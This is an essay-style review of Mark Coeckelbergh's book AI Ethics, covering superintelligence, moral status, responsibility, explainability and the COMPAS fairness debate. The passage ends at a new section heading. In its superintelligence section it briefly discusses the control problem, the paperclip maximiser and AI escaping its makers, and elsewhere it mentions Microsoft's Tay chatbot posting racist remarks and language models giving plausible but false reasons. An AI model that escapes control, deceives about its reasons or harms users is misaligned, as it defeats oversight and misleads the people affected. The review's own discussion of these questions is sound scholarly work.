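# Mark Coeckelbergh's AI Ethics (MIT Press, 2020)

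## The book and its case for setting superintelligence aside

*AI Ethics*, by the Belgian philosopher of technology Mark Coeckelbergh, is a short introduction to the moral and political questions that artificial intelligence raises. The MIT Press published it as an e-book on 5 February 2020 and as a paperback on 7 April. According to his University of Vienna page, Coeckelbergh has been Professor of Philosophy of Media and Technology there since 2015. He also advises governments. His curriculum vitae from the university lists Austria's Council for Robotics from 2017 and the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence from 2018.

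The book belongs to the MIT Press Essential Knowledge series, pocket-sized volumes in which specialists explain current subjects to nonspecialists. In the series foreword, MIT professor Bruce Tidor says the series is needed because opinions and shallow explanations are easy to come by, but the basic knowledge needed to judge them is much harder to find.

The twelve chapters move roughly from speculation to policy. Chapter 1 opens with the program AlphaGo beating the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, then turns to the AI already used in search engines, courts and cars. Chapter 2 covers superintelligence, chapter 3 the difference between humans and machines, and chapter 4 the moral status of AI. Chapters 5 and 6 explain the technology. The next five chapters cover privacy, manipulation and safety (7), responsibility and explanation (8), bias and the future of work (9), policy proposals (10) and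 the difficulties policymakers face (11). Chapter 12 is about how much attention AI deserves compared with climate change.

### What the book means by AI

The case against dwelling on superintelligence relies on an account of what AI is, which Coeckelbergh gives only in chapters 5 and 6. He defines AI as intelligence that code or machines display or simulate. General AI would be able to do any cognitive task a human can, while narrow AI works within one domain, such as playing chess or classifying images. Only narrow AI existed in 2020, and his chapters on ethics are about that kind.

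An algorithm is a sequence of instructions, like a recipe. In the older style of AI, programmers asked human experts for their rules and wrote them down as "if this, then that". A medical program of this kind could use a large body of expert knowledge to suggest a diagnosis. In machine learning, the programmer supplies an objective and a lot of data, and the program finds the rules. For example, a program can learn to recognize cats without being given a definition of one, by adjusting its model until it separates pictures of cats from other pictures as accurately as possible.

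Coeckelbergh explains the main variants of machine learning with an airport security system. In supervised learning, the programmer labels photographs of passengers as high or low risk, and the program learns to sort new passengers into those two groups. In unsupervised learning, the program forms its own groups without labels, and these may make statistical sense but mean nothing to the security staff. In reinforcement learning, the program receives feedback on whether a prediction was good or bad, and adjusts.

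Part of Coeckelbergh's point is that machine learning is not mysterious. It "is a statistical process", as quoted on a student's page, *Excerpts from Coeckelbergh on Ai Ethics*, and its underlying task is usually to recognise patterns. Patterns can mislead, as in an example he borrows from Tyler Vigen's book on spurious correlations, where the divorce rate in Maine tracked the consumption of margarine. A program could easily find that correlation, but it takes a person to see that it explains nothing. Coeckelbergh also argues that data are not a neutral copy of the world. He compares a dataset to a map, which somebody has drawn for a purpose and which leaves out whatever does not serve it.

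People take part at every stage, from posing the problem and gathering and cleaning the data to picking the algorithm, interpreting the result and deciding what to do about it. Coeckelbergh has two reasons for thinking this matters, one of which becomes outdated faster than the other. The first is a matter of principle. Following the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, he holds that AI lacks our grasp of what is relevant, and he adds that it also lacks experience and wisdom. The second is practical: "Without programmers and data scientists, the technology simply doesn't work."

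### The dream and the nightmare

Superintelligence is the idea that machines will surpass human intelligence. Coeckelbergh presents it mainly through the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 compared our possible future with the position of gorillas today, whose fate depends entirely on us. Bostrom describes two routes, either of which might end in an "intelligence explosion". In recursive self-improvement, an AI designs a better version of itself, which designs a better one still, and so on. In whole brain emulation, or uploading, engineers scan a biological brain, model it, and run the model as software, perhaps inside a robot body.

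The singularity is the moment at which technological change becomes so drastic that people can no longer understand it, and human affairs as we know them end. The inventor Ray Kurzweil took up the word in a 2005 book and put the date at around 2045. He expects human and machine intelligence to merge and people to go beyond the limits of their bodies. This hope connects him with transhumanism, the view that humans should use technology to overcome their biological limits and become smarter, healthier, longer-lived, and possibly immortal. Some transhumanists wonder why an intelligent being should keep any biological parts.

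Bostrom sees an existential risk in the same prospect. His best-known example is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth and everyone on it into raw material because nothing in that goal protects people, not out of malice. The control problem is how to build an AI that does what people want and takes their rights into account. It raises practical questions about whether to limit such a system's abilities and how to contain it.

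Coeckelbergh then goes back several thousand years to the *Epic of Gilgamesh*, from Mesopotamia, in which a king who has lost his friend looks for eternal life, finds a plant that restores youth, and loses it to a snake. In the legend of the Golem, a sixteenth-century rabbi makes a creature out of clay and loses control of it, which Coeckelbergh reads as an early version of the control problem. Unlike Victor Frankenstein, the rabbi eventually masters his creature. Mary Shelley's novel makes the creation of life a scientific project that uses electricity, then a very new technology. The monster runs away because his maker rejects him, and Coeckelbergh takes *Frankenstein* as a lesson that scientists should answer for what they make, not as an attack on science. But the fear of a creature that turns on its maker, which Isaac Asimov called the "Frankenstein complex", persisted in later fiction,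 from *Rossum's Universal Robots*, a 1920 play about rebelling robots, to the *Terminator* films.

The hope of escaping the body is much older than computers. Plato thought of the body as the soul's prison. The Gnostics, a religious movement in the second-century Mediterranean, regarded all matter as evil and wanted to free the divine spark from it. Uploading has the same aim but would use computers. Coeckelbergh stretches the comparison to ordinary machine learning, in which an algorithm draws a clean model out of messy data much as Plato's philosopher draws the form out of appearances. Santoni de Sio (2021) calls that passage insightful in his review, *Mark Coeckelbergh, AI Ethics, Mit Press, 2021*. The comparison is clever, but it is not obvious what follows from it, since the same could be said of any science that uses mathematics.

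Although transhumanists usually distance themselves from religion, Coeckelbergh sees a clear resemblance between the singularity and an apocalypse, in which a violent break in history is followed by a higher form of existence. Others still draw this comparison. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) finds in Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec the same promise that technology will free the mind from a mortal body.

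### The argument, and how well it holds

Coeckelbergh does not number his premises, but the case comes to something like this:

1. The hopes and fears about superintelligence repeat old stories, and those stories belong to particular cultures.
2. General AI, without which there is no superintelligence, may be impossible, and is otherwise a long way off.
3. Attention to it draws concern away from the harm that existing systems do now.

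Therefore AI ethics should start from AI in use.

Coeckelbergh's history of the old stories behind the fear of superintelligence is the most enjoyable part of the book, but it proves little by itself, because the origin of a fear does not show the fear to be false. People told stories about plagues long before anyone knew of bacteria. To discredit the worry about superintelligence by its origin, one would have to show that the stories are the only reason anybody has for it, and Coeckelbergh's own survey suggests otherwise. He names the mathematicians John von Neumann and I. J. Good among the people who first speculated about machines outrunning us. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, Vold and Harris (2021) trace a similar line from the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 to Alan Turing, who in 1951 warned the public to expect that intelligent machines would eventually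 "take control". By then, on their account, the concern had left science fiction. The paperclip machine also differs from Frankenstein's monster, which suffers and resents. It does exactly what its makers asked for, and the argument about it depends on how hard it is to state a goal properly, so one can accept or reject that argument without knowing the old stories.

The claim about particular cultures is shakier. Coeckelbergh argues that the story of humans and machines as rivals has less influence in Japan than in the West, because Shinto allows that a thing may have a spirit and Japanese popular culture shows robots as helpers. He may be right, but the contrast rests on a broad sketch of two civilisations. He also finds tales of artificial creatures in Sumerian, Chinese, Jewish, Christian and Islamic tradition, and describes the wish to live forever as one of humanity's oldest dreams.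 So the longing looks close to universal, and only the rivalry looks Western.

The history does explain the stories' influence. Coeckelbergh wants AI ethics to ask why certain stories spread, who tells them and who gains by it. Those are good questions, given that Kurzweil had worked as a director of engineering at Google since 2012 and that Elon Musk, who runs technology companies, repeats the warnings of doom in public. A vivid story can make a weak argument feel strong, which is a reason to examine the argument separately. Coeckelbergh never says that the stories refute it. The phrase "science fiction fantasies" in the book's abstract is harsher than the verdict in chapter 2.

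Coeckelbergh also argues that general AI may be impossible or far off, a point that now seems dated. He reports that some philosophers think it impossible in principle (chapter 3 gives their reasons), while Boden thinks it possible in principle but doubts it will happen in practice. He also cites a 2016 White House report that endorsed the view of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. If general AI is impossible, he writes, the vision of superintelligence has no bearing on AI ethics. In 2021 Santoni de Sio could still agree that such concerns were "ethically irrelevant for now", because nothing like general AI seemed close.

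The "for now" is out of date. Lyra (2024), in *Ética na inteligência artificial*, points out that the book came before the wave of generative AI that began with ChatGPT at the end of 2022. He also reports that when the Brazilian publisher asked for a preface, Coeckelbergh had ChatGPT write it and approved the text with very few changes. Lyra illustrates what "general" would mean with a chess program that wins the game, puts the pieces back in the box, gives interviews about the victory and manages the resulting appointments. Language models can now handle the interviews and appointments, but putting the pieces away still requires a robot.

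By December 2026 the leading models are general in the sense that one model can hold a conversation, write and correct software, do research mathematics, and carry out long tasks without anyone approving each step. These models still fail at things that people manage, and they are not what Bostrom meant by superintelligence. The 2016 estimate of "at least decades" has not expired either. But AI no longer fits the description of a set of tools for single tasks, which made superintelligence seem safely distant. Developers also use their models in the research that produces the next models. This is a partial version of Bostrom's recursive self-improvement, with people still directing it, and it weakens Coeckelbergh's observation that the technology stops working without programmers and data scientists. These developments don't affect his reason of principle, that AI lacks experience and wisdom,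 but that was never an argument that AI would stay weak. Heads of government have also begun to discuss how to keep AI under human control, which in 2020 was still largely a topic for philosophers and a few laboratories.

The reasoning had a gap even before the technology advanced. An uncertain and remote danger can still deserve early work if it is large and takes a long time to prepare for. Coeckelbergh supports early work in general. He wants ethics to come in while engineers are still developing a technology, not as complaints about the results afterwards, and chapter 11 defends what he calls proactive ethics. It is hard to see why that advice should not apply to general AI.

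Coeckelbergh takes the worry about distraction from the researchers Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, who argued in 2016 that talk of AI's distant effects draws concern away from the risks of systems already in use. He adds his own suggestion that the real danger in the near future may be that the systems are *not intelligent enough*, that we understand their social effects badly, and that we deploy them everywhere regardless. This is probably the best point in the chapter, and it doesn't depend on the claim about distraction, because it would be just as true if superintelligence were certain to arrive in 2045.

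The claim about distraction is an empirical claim about public attention, and Coeckelbergh offers no measurements to support it. Front pages and research budgets are limited, so superintelligence and present harms probably compete for them to some extent. But a person who worries about runaway AI doesn't necessarily worry less about a biased risk score in a criminal court. She might worry more, because she has started to think about machines that make decisions. The book itself covers both topics without apparent difficulty, giving twenty pages to superintelligence and most of the rest to present harms.

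The two concerns also overlap in substance. In chapter 7, Coeckelbergh discusses attackers who break into self-driving cars or the software behind a water supply, and notes that we all become more vulnerable as we hand more tasks to machines. Work on limiting what an AI system can access, or on stopping it when it goes wrong, addresses both this problem and Bostrom's.

It still makes sense to begin, as Coeckelbergh concludes, with the systems people actually use, because the facts about them are available and they have already harmed people. The stronger reading of his conclusion, that superintelligence can wait for another generation, depended on general AI being far away. Some of the systems in use in 2026 act for long stretches on their own, so even an ethics that starts from AI in use now encounters the control problem early, which Coeckelbergh did not expect.

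### The five-point programme

Chapter 2 closes with two ways out of the hype. One is to look beyond Western culture for other stories about machines. The other is a programme, and the remaining chapters carry it out in order:

1. Use philosophy and science to examine what the scenarios assume about AI and about human beings, for instance whether general AI is possible and what moral status an AI could have (chapters 3 and 4).
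2. Look in detail at what existing AI is and what it does in its various applications (5 and 6).
3. Discuss the concrete and urgent ethical and social problems those applications raise (7 to 9).
4. Think about AI policy for the near future (10 and 11).
5. Ask whether the public focus on AI is helpful, given the other problems we face, and whether AI should be our only focus (12).

Coeckelbergh is honest to include the last point, because if attention is scarce, the complaint against superintelligence also applies to his own subject, AI ethics.

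Chapter 2 does not use the term "applied ethics", but the programme fits it in the same sense that medical ethics does. It is moral philosophy that works on a particular practice, has to get the facts of that practice right, and hopes to change what people do. Chapters 5 and 6 provide the facts, and chapters 10 and 11 address the change. Coeckelbergh does not, however, pick a finished moral theory and apply it to cases. He is suspicious of moral reasoning that ignores a situation's social setting, and he keeps philosophical questions in the programme because he expects them to come back. For example, deciding who should answer for a self-driving car's mistake soon raises the question of what an agent is. He warns at the end of chapter 4 that an AI ethics with nothing to say about such questions would be a mere list of issues.

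The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* divides the field differently from Coeckelbergh. It covers AI systems as objects, meaning tools that people make and use; AI systems as subjects, which might act morally themselves; and the possibility of a superintelligence or singularity. Most of Coeckelbergh's chapters 7 to 9 would fall under objects and much of chapter 4 under subjects. The encyclopedia treats superintelligence as a separate topic, whereas Coeckelbergh discusses it near the start in order to set it aside.

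## Moral status, responsibility and explanation

Coeckelbergh begins in Chapter 3 by asking whether a machine could ever think as people do. The question matters later, when he argues that only human beings can be responsible for what an AI does, because that argument depends on some relevant difference between people and machines.

### Can a machine be like us?

The main argument against the idea comes from Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972. Following Martin Heidegger, Dreyfus held that people always find themselves in a situation that already makes sense to them. When a guest says it's cold in here, the host shuts the window without consulting a rule about remarks on temperature. A programmer could write such a rule, but the program would need a second rule for when the first applies, because a guest admiring a wine cellar might say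 the same thing. The second rule would need a third, and so on without end. So a machine that works by rules would always lack the human sense of context.

Lyra, who helped translate the book into Portuguese, places the philosophers Paul Churchland and Daniel Dennett on the other side. Dennett held that humans are conscious machines. If he is right, at least one kind of machine thinks, and it would take a special argument to show that no other kind can.

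The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Dreyfus was attacking programs made of explicit rules, and one can agree with him about those and still believe that the brain is some other kind of machine. Machine learning also changes the argument, as the chapter acknowledges, because a neural network picks up context from many examples. The language models of 2026 easily interpret the remark about the cold.

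John Searle's objection is harder to answer. In a 1980 paper, he imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following instructions, without knowing a word of Chinese. Searle accepts that the answers may be perfect but denies that anyone in the room understands them. Better performance can't refute this argument, but that also makes it unsatisfying, because it leaves us with no test that a thinking machine could pass.

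Coeckelbergh doesn't choose between them, as Koniar (2025) notes in *Etika umělé inteligence*, a review of the Czech translation. The chapter turns instead to posthumanism, which Coeckelbergh uses to mean the view that ethics and philosophy should stop placing the human at the centre and should loosen the boundary between humans and non-humans. Humanists want to defend people against machines, and transhumanists want to upgrade people. Posthumanists ask why the human should be the standard at all, and they hold that AI need not resemble us.

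Coeckelbergh finds a more practical version in the work of Don Ihde and Peter-Paul Verbeek, who study how people and particular technologies shape each other. For instance, someone who drives with a navigation app every day comes to know the city as a series of turns, while the app adjusts its routes to what drivers do. This is a good way to study technology, but it doesn't settle whether machines can think, and the argument in chapter 8 depends on the answer.

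### Agents and patients

Chapter 4 divides the question of moral status into moral agency and moral patiency. A moral agent can act in ways that others can judge right or wrong. A moral patient is a being to which others can owe moral consideration. Most adults are both, but a newborn baby is only a patient, because its parents owe it a great deal and nobody blames it for what it does.

One way to make a machine a moral agent might be to give it moral rules and ensure it obeys them. Some writers expect such a machine to judge better than people do, because it has no passions to mislead it. As Lyra reports, Coeckelbergh answers that, by that standard, a program that competently blocks malicious email would count as a moral agent. The program follows a good rule and protects people, but nobody would praise its character. Rules also conflict, as in Asimov's robot stories, and somebody has to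 judge whether a rule fits the case, which is Dreyfus's problem again.

In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen propose the more modest idea of functional morality, a machine's ability to take account of the ethical consequences of its actions without full moral agency. Koniar finds Coeckelbergh cautiously in favour. A self-driving car sometimes has to act in an emergency, so its designers should build it to choose acceptably. Unlike the spam filter, such a car would have to compare how different manoeuvres would affect the people nearby. In *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, Misselhorn similarly regards autonomous weapons as moral agents only in a functional sense.

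Functional morality is a reasonable goal for engineers because it doesn't require the car to care about anyone or to deserve blame. But people still have to decide which consequences the program counts and how heavily, so they make most of the moral judgments at the design stage.

### Standing as something that grows

Coeckelbergh's own contribution concerns patiency. He set it out in *Growing Moral Relations* (2012), and Coeckelbergh (2013), in *The Moral Standing of Machines*, restates it with robots in mind. The usual way to decide whether a being has moral status goes like this:

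1. This being has a certain property, such as the capacity to suffer.
2. Any being with that property has a certain moral status.
3. Therefore this being has that status.

He doubts both premises. Nobody can observe another being's consciousness directly, and there is no "Book of Values" that lists which properties count. The argument also makes poor sense of what people do, because it implies that those who respond to robots with affection or sympathy are confused. Elderly people who own Paro, a robot seal, stroke it and talk to it, yet many owners of robot pets know that they have a machine. Coeckelbergh says in an endnote to *AI Ethics* that people felt for Spot, a robot dog, when its developers kicked it as a test.

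Coeckelbergh suggests looking at relations when judging moral status. An animal has a place in an ecosystem and perhaps in a household, and a description that omits these relations omits something morally important. He puts more weight on the relation between the being and whoever is judging it. People's language and culture shape how they see a robot before they ask about its status, and calling it "the machine" rather than "my companion" already takes a moral position. Moral status therefore develops with a way of life and can change.

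Coeckelbergh does not conclude that robots have rights. In 2013 he doubted that people would ever have a full ethical relation with a robot. Koniar takes him to hold in *AI Ethics* that we should keep treating AI as a thing for now, though our view of it may change as our view of animals did.

In *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing* (2025), the American philosopher David Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reject the charge that they want to do without inner properties. They hold that these properties matter as they appear to us within a relationship. On their account, we usually first treat a being as one that matters and afterwards "find" the property that justifies doing so.

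The obvious objection is that a being that can suffer matters however anyone regards it. The owners and customers of a factory farm regard a pig as raw material, and nothing in their social life or language gives it any standing, yet its pain seems reason enough to treat it differently. If standing depends on relations, the pig's claim seems to depend on the attitudes of the people who mistreat it.

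Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that Jeremy Bentham's question, "Can they suffer?", is the wrong place to begin. In their view, an animal makes a claim on us when we meet it, before we have established anything about its nature. Their own example is industrial farming, where they argue that the relational approach reveals how language, technology and lack of contact turn animals into "whats" instead of "whos". They also deny that their approach lets people assign moral standing however they like, because once a society has established a being's standing, it is a social fact that no individual can undo at will.

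This shows how a relational thinker can criticise a society, but not what makes the criticism correct. The natural explanation of why it is wrong to treat a pig as a thing, but fine to treat a plank that way, is that the pig can feel, which is a property. The doubts about other minds don't help the relational view much either. A farmer may be unsure whether a pig is in pain, but any pain it feels doesn't come from the farmer's attitude. Sven Nyholm, one of the critics they quote, has a more plausible position. He accepts that people rarely reason from properties to treatment, but holds that properties still help determine which treatment is right. The relational view is convincing about how people come to grant or refuse moral standing, but much less convincing about what gives a being a claim on us.

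The debate on AI welfare in 2025 and 2026 mostly bases moral status on an entity's properties, such as sentience. Jeff Sebo's *The Moral Circle* (2025) argues that a high probability of sentience would be enough to give an AI moral status. Tim Brys, writing for VUB, a university in Brussels, opposes rights for machines at present but thinks Pope Leo is too certain that they are not conscious. In a discussion of *The Stakes of AI Moral Status*, one participant worries that very persuasive AIs could convince people that they are moral patients, or that they aren't, whatever the truth. This is a difficulty for a theory that ties moral standing to how an entity appears to us.

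### Who answers for a machine

In Chapter 8, Coeckelbergh asks who is responsible when an AI system harms somebody. He starts from two conditions for responsibility in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Under the control condition, the act must originate with the agent and be voluntary. Under the knowledge condition, the agent must know what they are doing. Someone whose arm a stranger pushes fails the first condition, and a nurse who gives a patient a drug from a mislabeled bottle fails the second, unless she ought to have checked.

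In Coeckelbergh's view, machines meet neither condition. They can act, in that they bring things about, but Lyra quotes the chapter as saying that they lack consciousness, free will, emotions and the ability to form intentions. It makes no sense to ask whether a car's software braked voluntarily. This is why the chapter's title refers to "a-responsible machines", which are neither responsible nor irresponsible. An employee who is given a task by a manager takes on some of the responsibility for it, but a machine can't, so all of the responsibility stays with people.

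In chapter 4, Coeckelbergh rejects using inner properties to decide who is a moral patient, but here he uses consciousness and free will to decide who is a responsible agent. He recognises the tension. In a companion paper to the chapter, *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (Coeckelbergh 2019), he says he assumes this criterion as a preliminary step, and leaves open whether it is a metaphysical truth or a social convention. *Transformations of Responsibility in the Age of Automation* (Coeckelbergh and Loh 2020) goes further and criticises the traditional idea of responsibility for depending on properties. The assumption is still sensible in practice, because a car can't apologise or pay damages, and blaming it would mostly help the people who built it.

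Finding the right people to hold responsible is difficult, partly because sometimes nobody has control at the crucial moment. A missile defence system may have to fire before any officer could decide, and trading software buys and sells faster than anyone can follow.

More often, many people each have a little control, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist and misogynistic remarks after talking with users on Twitter. One group of researchers mainly blamed the designers, the developers and those who decided to release it. Coeckelbergh isn't sure why the users should be so much less responsible. He accepts the idea of distributed responsibility, but points out that it doesn't settle how large each party's share is, and that each has an interest in playing down its own.

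Coeckelbergh adds the problem of many things. A faulty sensor may have contributed to the crash of Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, by feeding bad data to the plane's software. The sensor isn't AI, and the software might have worked well with a better sensor, so an investigator has to look at how the parts interact.

Programmers also build on code that other people wrote years earlier, and train systems on data that others collected for a different purpose. Face recognition software developed for medicine can end up with the police. Without records of who did what and when, nobody can trace a failure to its source.

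### The death in Arizona

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. It appeared at the time that the software had classified her as a false alarm. Coeckelbergh only lists the people and organisations who might be responsible, but his two conditions allow one to go further.

| Who | Control | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers | They wrote the program, each working on a part of it | They knew in general how it worked, not what it would do that night |
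| Car manufacturer | It built the vehicle but not Uber's driving software | It knew its own parts |
| Uber | It decided to test on public roads and set the rules for the tests | It had the test records and knew the most about the system's limits |
| Operator in the car | The operator could brake, given enough warning | The operator knew the job was to watch the road, but not when the software would fail |
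| Pedestrian | She chose where to cross | She had no reason to expect that software was driving |
| State of Arizona | It allowed the tests and could have set conditions | It depended largely on what companies disclosed |

Federal crash investigators later found that the operator had been looking at a phone. The operator therefore looks blameworthy on both counts, and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. But the investigators also found that Uber's software made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The operator had no say in that design, which the developers had chosen months earlier without knowing whom it would affect.

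Uber comes closest to meeting both conditions. It could have changed the software or kept the car off the road, and it was in the best position to know why it should. This is a problem for Coeckelbergh's framework, because Uber is a company and he starts from individual human agents. The companion paper raises the possibility that an organisation as a whole could be responsible, but calls it controversial and leaves it for another discussion, although it is the question that most needs discussing in this case.

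### Why explanations are owed

Aristotle lists several things of which a person may be ignorant, including whom they are acting on and what instrument they are using. Coeckelbergh thinks philosophers have neglected the instrument, which becomes important with machine learning. Anyone can follow the branches of a decision tree written by experts to its result. With a neural network, even the developers, who know in general how it works, can't say why it gave a particular person a particular score. Suppose a judge relies on such a score when she sentences someone. She knows she is passing sentence, but she doesn't know her instrument, so in one sense she doesn't know what she is doing. To act responsibly, she needs a system she can understand well enough. The knowledge condition therefore leads to explainability, which means being able to give reasons for an AI system's decision to the people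 affected.

So far the explanation is for the judge's benefit. The companion paper's main point is that we are responsible *for* what we do and also *to* the people we do it to, who can rightly ask why. In Coeckelbergh and Loh's example, a thief answers to a court, but has something to answer for only because of the owner of the stolen book. They call the owner the addressee and think that theories of responsibility have underestimated this role. In the judge's case, the addressee is the defendant.

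The two reasons are distinct, because a judge who understood the software perfectly but told the defendant nothing would meet the knowledge condition and still wrong him. This is a good argument for Coeckelbergh's addition, since an account that covers only the agent would give no grounds for criticizing her.

Coeckelbergh wants people to explain decisions, and engineers to build systems transparent enough to help them do so. He doesn't ask for a full causal history, because people explain things to one another by picking out what the other person needs to know. Developers should therefore ask those affected what they want explained. Where decisions are always made too fast for anyone to ask why in time, he thinks society should consider whether to automate them at all.

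An explanation can satisfy someone without being true. A bank clerk can give a refused customer a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the score, and a language model can generate many such reasons. Coeckelbergh's emphasis on what the listener wants to know increases this risk, so he would need to insist that the reasons given are the ones that produced the decision.

### The gap in the chapter, and a doubt about the remedy

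Santoni de Sio, who has also written on responsibility and AI, finds the chapter clear but expected it to refer to the literature on many hands and on the "responsibility gap", a term that Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004. The bibliography, as Hindawi reprints it, includes neither Matthias nor the standard works on many hands by Dennis Thompson and Ibo van de Poel. The companion paper cites both Matthias and van de Poel, so Coeckelbergh knew at least some of this work.

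The omission weakens the chapter's argument. Danaher explains in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that Matthias posed a dilemma. We normally hold the people who set how a machine operates responsible for its failures, but a machine that learns from experience can do things that nobody set. We must either accept harms for which no one is responsible or give up such machines. Later writers distinguished several gaps. After a crash there may be nobody to blame, nobody to give a public account, or nobody to pay, and closing one of these gaps doesn't close the others. For example, an insurer could compensate a victim's family without anyone having told them what went wrong. Coeckelbergh's argument about answerability concerns the missing account, and the chapter would be clearer if he said so.

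Some writers disagree with Coeckelbergh. Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. He argues that either we can trace the harm to a person, or there is no fitting person to blame and it is a mistake to demand one. Danaher thinks we should welcome some gaps. A doctor with two dying patients and time to save only one will wrong somebody whatever she does, and handing such tragic choices to a machine could spare people part of the burden. Even in these cases, the family of the patient who died would still want to know why, and on Coeckelbergh's argument they have a right to ask. The companion paper agrees that some choices about AI are tragic, but concludes that people should discuss them openly and in advance.

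Lyra finds the companion paper clearer than the chapter, but doubts that either would work in practice. Coeckelbergh wants developers to prepare to explain a system while they are designing it. Lyra asks how a hurried, technically minded society with little taste for reflection would come to accept that duty, especially in the places where people build the technology. Lyra thinks this would take substantial reform of education and culture. Coeckelbergh calls for changes in technical education, but well-taught engineers still work for companies that want to release their products, and he says little about why a company would delay a release to prepare explanations.

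## Bias, work and policy

Chapter 9 is about bias, a systematic skew in data, design or use that treats some people or groups differently. Bias can make a defendant's sentence unfair even when he gets an honest explanation of it. Coeckelbergh points out that discrimination is much older than computers, and that hand-written expert systems could be biased too. He worries that machine learning will perpetuate old injustices and spread them further.

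### How bias gets in

Bias can enter at any stage of developing and using an AI program. Suppose a company trains a program on its past hiring decisions and uses it to sort job applications. If its managers used to prefer men, the program will learn to favor men. A developer may treat unbroken employment as a sign of reliability, which counts against people who stopped work to raise children. The company may then use the program in a country whose school certificates were not in the training data. None of this requires anyone to dislike women or foreigners, and Coeckelbergh stresses that bias is often unintended. In *Ethics of artificial intelligence*, a short article that makes many of the book's arguments, Coeckelbergh (2019) adds that a program trained on text from the internet can pick up bias from the texts and even from the language itself, such as English.

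Coeckelbergh doubts that anyone can remove bias entirely. A hiring program is meant to discriminate between suitable and unsuitable candidates, and it would be useless if it treated all applicants the same. So we have to ask which differences in treatment are unjust. As Koniar reports, developers can let a program mirror the world as it is, or they can train it on idealised data and build in positive discrimination. For example, an image search for "chief executive" could show mostly men, because most chief executives are men, or it could show equal numbers of men and women, and developers can't use better statistics to decide which it should do.

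### COMPAS and the arithmetic of fairness

The chapter's first example is COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. According to Lyra, Coeckelbergh takes it from Hannah Fry's *Hello World* (2018). The original analysis, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), compared the scores of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years. It counted scores of 5 and above, on a scale of 1 to 10, as "higher risk".

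| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those who did not reoffend, share rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those rated higher risk, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher risk. But the last row shows that the rating predicted reoffending almost equally well for both groups. Defenders of COMPAS replied that it was not racially biased by this standard, which designers of psychological tests have long used.

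Both sides had calculated correctly. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2016) traced the conflict to the two groups' reoffending rates in the data, which were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. A small example, which is not from the book, shows how this works. There are two groups of 100 people, and a score flags some of them as dangerous.

| | Group A | Group B |
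|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| People flagged | 50 | 30 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 30 | 18 |
| Predictive value (flags that prove right) | 30 of 50 = 60% | 18 of 30 = 60% |
| Reoffenders missed | 20 of 50 = 40% | 12 of 30 = 40% |
| Harmless people flagged | 20 of 50 = 40% | 12 of 70 = 17% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the score misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet people who would not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. The court could raise the score needed for a flag in group A until the false alarm rates matched. It would then miss more of group A's reoffenders and treat two people with the same score differently because of their group.

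Chouldechova's formula makes the point general. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the predictive value, FNR the share of reoffenders missed, and FPR the share of harmless people flagged:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If a predictor has the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates must differ. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes two exceptions, groups with equal base rates and a predictor that makes no mistakes. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a proof that a third standard, flagging the same share of each group, conflicts with each of the other two. The arithmetic shows that COMPAS had to have some gap in its error rates, but not that the gap had to be as large as it was.

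Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, suppose that people respond to penalties. An authority could then remove the conflict between the standards by adjusting the penalties until both groups offended at the same rate. But the same classification might bring a heavier fine for members of one group than for members of the other, and many people would find that at least as unfair.

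Somebody therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters, and the answer depends on what the score is for. When a court uses a score to decide whom to detain, a false alarm jails a harmless person, which is a strong reason to equalise false alarm rates across groups. A doctor who applies one threshold to all patients needs a given score to indicate the same risk for every patient. Where a flag leads to extra support instead of punishment, a false alarm may even be welcome. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and Coeckelbergh means the same when he argues that judging bias requires a view of justice.

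The formula also does not address a problem with the data. ProPublica counted people as reoffending if they were arrested on a new charge. If the police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, the figures of 51% and 39% partly reflect policing, and a score can predict arrests equally well for both groups while overstating how often Black defendants reoffend. Mühlhoff (2025), in *The Ethics of AI*, adds that some mistakes never come to light. Court records show when someone who was wrongly released reoffends, but a person who was wrongly locked up has no chance to prove the prediction false. The developers therefore learn least about the errors that fall mainly on Black defendants.

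Santoni de Sio agrees that we need a theory of justice but finds few pointers to one in the chapter. He asks whether traditional civil rights would be enough, or whether we should turn to John Rawls, Jürgen Habermas or feminist theory. Koniar likewise finds that Coeckelbergh hints at a theory of justice for AI without specifying it. The objection is fair, because a single page on how different views of justice apply to COMPAS would have helped a lot, and Coeckelbergh could have written it without taking a side. Someone who thinks the state should treat equal risks alike will defend COMPAS, while someone who thinks harmless people should run the same risk of jail whatever their race will reject it. A follower of Rawls, who judges inequalities by what they do for the worst off, would ask how each rule affects poor neighbourhoods, where many of the people who go to jail and many victims of crime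 live.

### Privacy, unpaid labour and work

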